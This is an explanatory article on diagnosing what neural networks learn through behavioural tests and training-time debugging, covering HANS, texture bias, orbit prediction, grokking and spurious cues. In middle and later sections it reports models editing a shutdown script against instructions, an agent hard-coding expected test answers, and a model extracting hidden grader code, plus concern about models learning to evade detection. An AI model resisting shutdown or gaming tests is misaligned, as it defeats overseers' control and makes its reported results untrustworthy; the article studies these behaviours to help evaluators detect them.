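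| First sentence → second sentence | Correct answer | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Implied | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | Not implied | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | Not implied | 4% | 76% | 41% |
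| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | Not implied | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The first and last rows together show that all the copies nearly always answered "implied" for passive sentences, whether or not it was true, so the first row isn't evidence that they understand the passive voice. Copies with similar MNLI scores differ in the two middle rows. Across all the pairs of this type where the shortcut fails, the best copy got 55%, so even that copy was far from mastering the grammar.

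The differences on HANS also correspond to differences in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who grouped the same 100 copies by "basin". Two copies are in the same basin if one can move from one set of weights to the other without the loss rising much. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting the copies by their scores on the sentences where the shortcut fails. So a test that used only outputs had found a real internal division, although it couldn't have shown what the division consisted of.

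### Underspecification

The usual name for this problem, *underspecification*, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2022). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in use.

One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model. At first, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Suppose the early data show growth of 0.25 per day. Both β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 fit this. Yet the standard equations predict a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 36% in the second. More data from the first week won't help much, because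 both versions fit it equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, language models and medical systems. For example, they trained several copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies performed alike on photographs from camera types in the training data, but their performance differed more on a camera type that was absent from it.

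A developer can add training examples that rule out the unwanted solutions, or choose a design that makes them harder to learn. McCoy and colleagues suggest both for BERT. But the developer first has to know which unwanted solutions to look for.

### Finding out what a network uses

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with young children, who can't explain how they decide what a word means. In one well-known experiment, a child sees an unfamiliar object and hears that it is a "dax". She is then shown two more objects, one with the same shape but a different colour and one with the same colour but a different shape, and asked which is also a dax. Children tend to choose the one with the same shape.

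Ritter, Barrett, Santoro and Botvinick at DeepMind (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers on an equivalent choice between shape and colour, and the networks also tended to favour shape. But the strength of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, even though they classified ordinary images about equally well.

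Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was about 22%. The team then trained the same design on pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks, so that texture no longer predicted the right answer, and the network's figure rose to about 81%.

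The later result doesn't contradict the DeepMind study, since a network can prefer shape to colour and texture to shape. A conflict input shows only which of the competing cues the network prefers, not how it would treat a cue that the experimenter left out. Someone who had read only the DeepMind study might therefore have overlooked texture and concluded that image classifiers recognise objects by their shape, as children do.

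### Editing a prompt to test an explanation

An investigator can create a conflict input for a language model by changing a few words of the prompt. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models, including OpenAI's o3, had interfered with a shutdown. The models were working through a series of simple maths problems when they received a warning that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. In some runs, a model edited or disabled the shutdown script so that it could carry on, even though the prompt had instructed it to allow the shutdown.

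One explanation is that these models act to preserve themselves. Another is that the prompt gave them two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they prioritized the first. Both explanations fit the original runs, but they predict different results if the prompt gives the shutdown instruction priority, because a model that acts to preserve itself should still resist.

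Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran this test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over completing the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. This is good evidence that those models had been resolving an ambiguity in that setting, and the team got it without access to any weights.

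The result doesn't cover every model or every prompt. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade, 2025) reported that some models kept interfering with shutdown despite explicit instructions. The rate also depended on how clearly the prompt gave the instruction, whether the prompt hinted at self-preservation, and where in the prompt the instruction appeared. An ambiguity between two instructions doesn't obviously explain all of these effects, so there may be explanations beyond the original two.

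### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Conflict inputs sometimes have to come from a new task, because no input in the original task separates the mechanisms. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses.

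Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a network would resemble if it learned to predict orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The team then trained the network a little further, to output the force on each planet instead of its position. A network that already worked with masses, distances and forces should need only a few examples to do this, but this one did badly. The team took the forces it predicted in five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. As a check,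 the team gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions.

They repeated the exercise with Othello, a board game played with discs on 64 squares. Their networks had learned from lists of moves and nearly always predicted legal ones. When they trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it got many squares wrong, but its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The network had kept enough information to choose a legal move and lost some of the rest, so it was doing something between tracking the board and memorising sequences of moves.

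Further training changes the weights, so these experiments need more than black-box access. But they are still behavioural tests, because the team drew its conclusions from outputs. They show how the network extends its learning to new tasks, but not where the problem lies inside it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the same network for a cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random initial embedding, so neighbouring intervals started out no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu's team reconstructed positions from the trained embeddings, a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to learn a force that depends on them.

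In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They found that the number of past positions available to the network then decided what it learned. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With a short one, it formed internal representations of the force. This makes sense, because Newton's law needs only the two latest positions, r(t) and r(t−Δt), to give the next one:

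r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + (Δt)² · acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Liu's team used simplified orbits around a fixed sun, so the result may not carry over directly to the larger simulation. But it means the failure of Vafa's network was not due to a limit of transformers in general.

### The argument behind a conflict input

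The experiments on sentences, images and prompts all rely on roughly the same argument:

1. The network works by one of the mechanisms on a list.
2. These mechanisms would give different outputs for a particular input.
3. The network handles that input in the same way as ordinary ones.
4. Its output is the one that a particular mechanism on the list predicts.
5. Therefore, the network uses that mechanism on ordinary inputs.

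The argument is valid, so if the conclusion is wrong, at least one of the first four statements must be false. Statement 2 was false in Pfungst's early trials with Clever Hans, because the horse could sometimes see around the blinders. Statement 3 is doubtful for the cat with an elephant's skin, because such an animal is unlike anything in the training data, and a network might weigh the cues differently when they conflict than it does in a normal photograph. Experimenters can reduce this risk by using mild conflicts as well as extreme ones. Editing one sentence of a prompt is a smaller departure from normal use than giving a cat an elephant's skin.

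Statement 4 often holds only some of the time. A copy of BERT that gets 40% of the swapped sentences right can't be using either the word-matching shortcut or the grammar consistently. It may combine the two, or use another cue that correlates with grammar in some sentences. Reporting that such a copy "uses the shortcut" would hide this.

Statement 1 is the most serious difficulty, because the true mechanism may not be on the list. More inputs don't solve this if the investigator chooses them all to distinguish between mechanisms she has already thought of. For example, a thousand images that set shape against colour would never have revealed a preference for texture.

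Investigators can still look for signs that the list is incomplete. One sign is an output that none of the listed mechanisms would produce, such as "bicycle" for the cat with the elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues left such answers out of the percentages they reported, so a reader should also check how many there were. Another sign is a pattern in the errors, like the incorrect Othello boards that allowed the correct moves. The proportion of correct boards alone would not have revealed that pattern.

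### Behavioural tests or internal analysis

Cherep and colleagues argue that developers should make behavioural tests a standard part of evaluating AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions to complete a task. In one of their examples, two agents each have to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests. One finds the cause and corrects it, while the other writes in the expected answers for the few cases the tests check. Both programs then pass. A reviewer could distinguish the agents by examining their edits, or by running the programs on cases neither agent had seen.

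They define such a test by what it can identify. Let M be the usual score and φ some property of interest, such as an agent's strategy. If two agents have the same M but different φ, M doesn't identify φ. A behavioural test is a further measurement B, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ differs. They add that casually reading a few records of an agent's actions is no substitute, because the sample is small and people tend to see what they expect.

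The definition is useful because it requires an evaluator to say which property she wants to measure. However, it assumes that B differs whenever φ differs, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. To know this, she would need to know every strategy that an agent might use, which is statement 1 of the argument again. And if φ is a property of the internal computation, B may not exist. For example, no record of actions could distinguish the two networks that compute |x|.

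Cherep and colleagues regard internal analysis as complementary. They think it can support strong claims about causes within a system, but is hard to turn into a description of how the system will behave in different environments. Vafa and colleagues have a related reservation about *probes*, simple models used to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Probes may recover several descriptions of an Othello board, and a successful probe doesn't show which of them the network uses.

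The case for examining networks' internals is strongest when their outputs are too similar to tell them apart. Sun and Toneva used their method to compare activations in two families of language model, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that each family completes such sentences with its own circuit. The comparison scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights matched one with 160 million, which suggests that studying the small model could explain the large one on this task. Sun and Toneva didn't have to propose an algorithm first, so an incomplete list of candidates did less harm, but they relied on the earlier studies to identify the unimportant parts of each model.

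Behavioural tests are the easier place to start, and they are often enough to reject an explanation that credits a network with too much ability. Tests on the HANS sentences, for example, ruled out a reliable grasp of grammar without any examination of the weights. Internal analysis is worth the extra effort when someone needs to know why a test failed, as with the scrambled map in the orbit network.

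Even with access to the weights, researchers may not be able to determine a network's mechanism. Researchers disagree about the Clock and the Pizza, although they had the same small networks, could test all 3,481 inputs, and could read every activation.

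## Debugging by watching outputs during training, and when it fails

Most people who train networks never try to work out the algorithm inside. They want to know whether something is broken, and they usually have to decide while training is still going on, from a few losses, scores and sample outputs. *Debugging intuition* is the practical ability they develop to tell what is wrong with a network from this evidence.

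Developers watch outputs during training because faulty training code often produces no error message. In ordinary software, a misspelt name or a missing file usually stops the program. In neural network code, the arithmetic tends to run anyway, and the loss still falls. A *silent failure* is a fault that raises no error and leaves the outputs plausible. The fault may be in a library rather than the developer's own code. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined 1,168 issue reports for TensorFlow, a popular library for building networks, and identified 77 reproducible silent bugs in the library.

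### A recipe of checks

Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's AI team, set out probably the best-known version of these habits in *A recipe for training neural networks* (2019). His general rule is to add one thing at a time, predict what should happen, and investigate if it doesn't.

Before writing any network code, he spends hours looking through thousands of examples from the data. He has found duplicates, corrupted images and wrong labels this way. A test score may not reveal such faults, and duplicates shared between the training and test sets can even raise it. He also sorts the examples by anything he can measure and looks at the extremes, where he almost always finds a bug. Later he looks at the examples again as they enter the network, because the code that prepares them may have cropped, rescaled or mislabelled them.

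The next check is the loss before training. For a network that classifies images, the usual loss on one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. With ten possible labels, an untrained network should give each a probability of about 0.1, so the loss should be about ln 10, or 2.3. A starting loss of 9 means that the network is confidently wrong, often because the random starting weights in its last layer are too large. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) reports starting losses of two to six times the expected value in two published image classifiers set up for ten labels.

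Poor initialization can also make the loss curve misleading. If the network's initial predictions don't match how common each label is, the loss drops steeply while it learns the proportions, even though it has learned nothing about the images. Karpathy therefore also trains a copy of the network with all inputs set to zero. This copy can learn only the proportions, so if the real network does no better, it is not getting any information from its inputs.

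He then trains the network on a single *batch*, a group of examples that it processes together, using as few as two examples. Even a small network has far more weights than it needs to memorise two answers, so the loss should fall to its lowest possible value, usually zero, and each prediction should match its label. If this doesn't happen, something is probably stopping the loss from changing the weights properly. However, success reveals little about the data, since a network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones.

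During longer runs, he repeatedly plots the network's predictions for the same few examples. Because the examples are fixed, any movement comes from changes in the weights. If the predictions swing back and forth, the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, may be so high that the adjustments overshoot. If the predictions hardly move, it may be too low. An average loss over thousands of examples can hide some of these swings.

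Many developers also look one by one at the test examples with the highest losses. The recipe doesn't list this as a separate step, but it gives a reason to do it. Karpathy regards a network as, in effect, a compressed version of its training data, so someone who knows the data can often see where a wrong prediction came from. If the X-rays with the highest losses all show an obvious cloudy patch in the lung but are labeled "healthy", the labels are probably wrong. If they are all of children, the training set may have contained too few children. If nothing in the data explains an error, a bug is a likely cause.

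These checks work when a fault worsens a measured score or produces an answer the observer can see is wrong. A worse score helps only if the observer knows what score to expect. A network that reaches 91% looks like a success to someone who doesn't know that correct code would have reached 94%. The recipe therefore includes training a very simple model and measuring human accuracy on the same task for comparison.

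### How many faults the checks catch

The recipe comes from one expert's experience. Gwardys tested part of it in an experiment. He took 103 working models and inserted 17 kinds of silent bug, one at a time, which gave him 1,411 faulty versions. He then counted how often each check failed on the faulty version after passing on the original. Training on a single batch caught 24% of the bugs. An automatic monitor, which watched the losses, weights and weight adjustments over 100 training steps, caught 43%. The results varied greatly between bugs:

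| Inserted bug | Caught by training on one batch | Caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The weight adjustments contain invalid numbers | 98% | 76% |
| The learning rate is zero | 89% | 77% |
| Half of each input never reaches the network | 8% | 11% |
| The training procedure leaves out the last layer | 5% | 77% |
| The network contains a layer that it never uses | 0% | 77% |
| Examples in the same batch get mixed together | 0% | 1% |

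Testing whether a network can memorise a single batch will catch a learning rate of zero, which prevents it from memorising anything, but will usually miss a bug that cuts off half of each image, because the network can still memorise a few half-images.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how many bugs the recipe would catch. Gwardys was comparing the checks with his own tool, which caught 78% of the bugs. His single-batch test required only a 10% fall in the loss, while Karpathy wants the lowest loss possible, a stricter test that should catch more bugs. But even a stricter threshold wouldn't catch a bug that still lets the network memorise the batch perfectly.

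Real bugs also turn up in places the experiment didn't cover. Gwardys went through 28 cases from Stack Overflow and found that nine were silent bugs, six of them outside the model. In one of those six, the program shuffled the inputs and labels separately, so they no longer matched. A network can memorise a batch of mismatched pairs, but a person who looks at the pairs has a good chance of noticing the error.

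*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) argues that diagnosing problems by inspecting plots of a network's activations and weight adjustments takes time and skill, and proposes a program that runs checks automatically. This saves effort, but someone still has to decide in advance what to check.

### Faults that the network compensates for

Training adapts the weights to whatever the code actually does, so the network can learn to cancel out a bug. Karpathy gives an example from *data augmentation*, in which developers add altered copies of the training images for variety. They often mirror an image left to right. If the label depends on left and right, the code has to change the label too, which is easy to forget.

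Suppose a network classifies photographs of cars by whether the car is turning left or right. The code mirrors half of the training photographs but doesn't change their labels, so a mirrored photograph of a left turn shows a right turn with the label "left". A network that uses only the car's direction gets every mirrored photograph wrong. But mirroring also reverses the lettering on number plates, and a network that switches its answer when the lettering is backwards can get nearly every photograph right, so training favours that solution.

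The network does well on the test photographs, which have normal lettering. Karpathy calls it shocking that a network with this bug can still work pretty well. The network may do worse on cars with unreadable plates, but the developer sees only a slightly lower score and has little reason to expect a higher one.

She could find the bug by looking at the mirrored photographs together with their labels. She could also find it from outputs alone by running a test photograph through the network, then running its mirror image as a conflict input. A correctly trained network would change its answer from "left" to "right", but this one still answers "left". However, the loss curve would give her no reason to try this test.

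Networks can also compensate for a bug that mixes information between examples in a batch. Karpathy has come across this a few times, when code rearranged the data incorrectly and one example affected the output for another. The network typically still trains reasonably well because it learns to ignore the other examples.

Gwardys found a bug of this type in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library. The network cuts each image into windows and gives every window information about the whole image. All of the first image's windows come before any of the second's, but the code assigned the whole-image information by cycling through the images, so many windows received information about a different image. When he ran images alone and then in a batch of four, their output scores differed by up to 0.01, compared with an average score size of 0.21.

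According to Gwardys, the loss and accuracy curves cannot reveal this bug. His test, which requires only black-box access, replaces one image in a batch with a copy of another and checks whether the outputs for the remaining images change. They shouldn't, and after he corrected a single function call in GCViT, they stayed the same to within rounding error. The outputs can therefore reveal the bug, but only if someone deliberately varies the batch.

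### A spurious cue in the test set

Suppose a tag in the corner of an X-ray matches the diagnosis in 95 of 100 test images. Each of the other five is either a pneumonia scan without the tag or a healthy scan with it. One model uses only the tag. Another uses the appearance of the lungs and has a 5% chance of error on each image, regardless of the tag.

| | Errors on the 95 images where the tag matches | Errors on the 5 images where it doesn't | Total errors |
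|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-only model | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Lung model, on average | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |

Counting errors can't separate the two models, because both score about 95%. But the developer can separate them if she records whether the tag matches the diagnosis in each image. Suppose she finds that the errors fall on exactly the five images where it doesn't match. The tag-only model produces this pattern with probability 1. The lung model would have to get those five images wrong and the other 95 right, which has a probability of:

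0.05<sup>5</sup> × 0.95<sup>95</sup> ≈ 0.0000000024

This probability is about 2 in a billion. The lung model makes exactly five errors in about 18% of test sets of this size, but there are about 75 million ways to choose five images out of 100, and the errors would have to fall on one particular set of five.

In practice the evidence would be weaker, because real errors are not random. The five mismatched scans might all come from a small clinic with a poor machine, and even a sound model might fail on scans of that quality. A model that uses both the tag and the lungs could produce a similar pattern. The developer can check by covering the tag on the same scans and running the model on them again.

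If the tag matches the diagnosis in all 100 images, the test set cannot show that the model relies on the tag. The tag-only model makes no errors, so it looks better than the lung model and there are no mistakes to inspect.

Karpathy advises developers to remove inputs that may carry a spurious signal, because they make it easier to overfit a small dataset. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold for new ones. A test set usually exposes overfitting, but it doesn't expose a network's reliance on a tag that works equally well in training and testing. A developer has to suspect the tag before she can test for it, and researchers have run experiments on how often people suspect such signals.

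### Internal change behind a flat test score

A network can still be learning when its test score has stopped moving. In delayed generalisation, which researchers call *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, before rising to nearly 100%.

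The finished network arranged the numbers in circles and relied on five of them. Once the team knew which five, they could go back to earlier stages of training and compute two new quantities:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the part of the output that corresponds to the five circles remains. It is low if the circles are enough to do the addition.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when that part is missing. It is low if the network can answer them without the circles, as it can when it has memorised them.

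These measures divided the training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss curves | The team's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls and test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls and restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Excluded loss levels off and restricted loss keeps falling |

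For 8,000 epochs the network came to depend more and more on the circles, while the two curves a developer would normally watch stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues think *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, was probably responsible. The network can get the sums right with smaller weights by using the circles than by memorising a list of sums, so weight decay favours the circles and then removes what the network had memorised.

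The test score improves only in the last phase because the network can't answer new sums correctly until it has a general method and no longer relies on memorisation, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains. That paper found the same three phases, with some overlap, in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar constraint, so a developer looking at flat loss curves at epoch 8,000 could not tell whether the network was about to generalise or never would. In his recipe, Karpathy recommends using the loss on held-out data to decide when to stop, which would probably have ended this run too early. But he also warns that networks keep improving for longer than people expect, and describes a model that he accidentally left training over a winter break and found in January to be the best in its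 field.

Logging the sum of the squared weights would have given her a clue, since it fell steadily while the circles were forming. But she couldn't have told from it what the network was building or when the test score would jump. Nanda and colleagues could not predict the jump even with their own measures. The delay also varies between set-ups. In an *ExPLAIND* (2025) experiment on the same task, the network had nearly mastered the training sums by step 800 and got every test sum right by step 1,939.

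A flat score after the jump may not last either. Varma and colleagues (2023, described by Barez and colleagues) explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. They predicted that a network that had already generalised could return to memorising if trained further on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

It is less clear how often flat curves hide changes like these in large models. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures took a lot of manual work and apply only to small networks on one task. Their networks also showed no delay when they had enough training data. Barez and colleagues report that grokking also occurs outside such algorithmic tasks, but that researchers usually derive measures of this kind from the finished mechanism. The measures are therefore more useful for explaining a past training run than for deciding whether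 to stop one in progress.

### Reward earned by exploiting the grader

A fault can also raise the score. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the grader is often a set of tests that the model's program must pass. The developer hopes the average score, or *reward*, will go up, but it also goes up if the model learns to pass the tests without solving the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Nanda and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which making a model as little as 30% larger could make reward hacking appear.

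An evaluation of a finished model shows roughly how much this can distort a score. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half of the time.

The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal information about hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted such attempts:

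| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. A grader that checked only whether the final answers passed would give the result in the last row, which is more than twenty times the result in the first.

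METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

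Fixing the grader is the obvious remedy, but finding every weakness in advance is hard. METR had already revised this set of tasks in January 2026, changing or removing some because they were easy to exploit or incorrectly scored.

Inspecting the worst errors won't reveal these exploits, because they are among the successes. Suppose a model passes 75 of 100 tasks, and 30 of those passes are exploits. A developer who reads ten randomly chosen passes has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one exploit. But if only 2% of a large number of passes are exploits, a sample of ten will contain none about 82% of the time. She also has to recognise an exploit, which may be difficult if the model has disguised it.

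For the same reason, a fall in detected cheating does not always mean that a model cheats less. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR would be more concerned about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

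## How knowing the data affects whether people spot faults

A spurious cue like the hospital tag is easy to test for once somebody suspects it, but whether anyone does depends on what they know. A radiologist has domain familiarity, so she can see that a diagnosis is wrong. An archivist who knows where the scans came from has training-set familiarity, and might guess that the tags could cause trouble. An engineer whose colleague has warned her about the tags has fault knowledge, and can check for them.

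### Recognising a wrong answer

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The researchers recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some machine learning experience. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's label and a heat map of the pixels that influenced that label. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

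The models sorted dogs into ten breeds. One model was sound, and the team planted four kinds of fault:

- **A spurious cue.** In the training photographs, each breed had its own background. Beagles always appeared in a canyon, for example, and pugs on a highway. Participants saw dogs on these same backgrounds.
- **Wrong labels.** The team gave every training photograph a random label.
- **Damaged weights.** The team reset the model's last layer to random values.
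- **Unfamiliar breeds.** The sound model received photographs of breeds that it had not learned, so every label it gave was wrong.

The median ratings for the first two faults depended partly on how the team computed the heat map. *Gradient* measures how much the output score changes when a pixel changes slightly. *SmoothGrad* averages this measure over many noisy copies of the photograph, and *Integrated Gradients* adds it up along a path from a black image to the photograph.

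| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last row may have two entries in the wrong order. The appendix gives the SmoothGrad version a mean of 1.31, but a median of 2 on this scale requires a mean of at least 1.5. Either way, participants clearly rejected this model, as they did the models with damaged weights and unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they relied mostly on the labels rather than the heat maps, since someone who knows what a pug looks like can see that the label "Great Pyrenees" is wrong.

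Domain familiarity may explain this result, but the study didn't compare people who had it with people who lacked it. Adebayo and colleagues chose breeds they knew themselves and gave every participant a short guide to them. They acknowledge that people might not rely on the labels in a task where they have no expertise. For instance, someone who can't read an X-ray can't tell that the label "healthy" is wrong.

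The model with wrong labels was also an extreme case. Its labels were random, so it had nothing to learn from them, and a model that guesses among ten breeds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting four dogs right. Real datasets usually have far fewer wrong labels. In a separate experiment, the team trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the labels flipped, and the network still got 88% of the test images right. A tester who saw four of its answers would find no mistakes about 60% of the time.

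The model with the spurious cue was harder to judge, probably because most of its labels were right. The team's bird-and-dog network, trained with spurious backgrounds, was 97% accurate on images with matching backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heat map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some would still have sold the model. With Integrated Gradients, the mean rating was slightly higher for this model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81).

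Every participant saw heat maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models from their labels alone. Finding that out would require an *outputs-only baseline*, a condition in which people see the inputs and the model's outputs but no explanation.

### Being warned about a cue

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added this baseline. They also randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

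The researchers used three cues: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They point out that deciding whether a cue is spurious takes domain expertise. A hospital tag is clearly unrelated to a patient's age. A mark from a portable scanner is harder to judge, because hospitals often use these machines for patients who are too ill to move.

Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Apart from the baseline, there were three conditions, each with a different kind of explanation:

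- **Heat maps**, computed with SmoothGrad.
- **Concept scores.** The user collects images that share some feature, such as a tag, and the method estimates how strongly that feature affects the score for a particular label.
- **Influential training images.** The method ranks the training images by how much each affected the model's answer.

These were the median ratings:

| Shown with the labels | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
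|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only the outputs rated the spurious model 4, whether or not they had been warned. The warning lowered only their rating of the sound model. It made them more suspicious but didn't help them tell which model was faulty.

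Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. The influential training images may have helped less than this rating suggests, since people who saw them gave every model a 3.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a warning is useless without an explanation. The participants had to judge the examples they were given. The researchers could edit images, and they used only outputs to check which models relied on a cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to that class:

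spurious score = P(the model answers j after the cue is added, given that it did not answer j before)

Here j is the class that the cue was paired with in training. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Each edited image is a conflict input. An engineer who had been warned and could paste a tag onto a photograph could therefore have caught the fault without any explanation. Knowing about a fault seems to help most when a person can choose the inputs.

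### Whether the explanations contain the answer

The 2022 study also measured the explanations without human judges, on dog photographs and on X-rays of hands and knees. For the hand X-rays, the model had to estimate the age group of the patient's bones, and the cue appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Each of the team's three measures compares two explanations. Heat maps are compared using a standard index of visual similarity, and the team regards 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

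The scores below are for Gradient heat maps of hand X-rays:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | Someone who knows the cue can confirm that the model uses it | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | The spurious and sound models' maps of an image without the cue | Someone who doesn't know the cue has no reason to worry | 0.37 | 0.28 |
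| False alarm | The spurious and sound models' maps of an image with the cue | The sound model also appears to use the cue | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A heat map can therefore give some confirmation to a person who already suspects the tag, but not to one who suspects the blur. False alarms are a problem even for the tag, because the sound model's map often highlights it too.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps don't reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about. Their cause-for-concern score for the tag was 0.37, which means that the spurious model's maps looked quite different from the sound model's even on images without a tag. This is consistent with their conclusion, because an engineer usually has no sound model to compare with and so can't see the difference.

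The other kinds of explanation also depended on someone asking about the right feature. When the team scored only anatomical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores didn't reliably distinguish the spurious model from the sound one. The influential training images could even give false reassurance that the spurious model understood the class, because more of its top-ranked images came from the same class as the test image.

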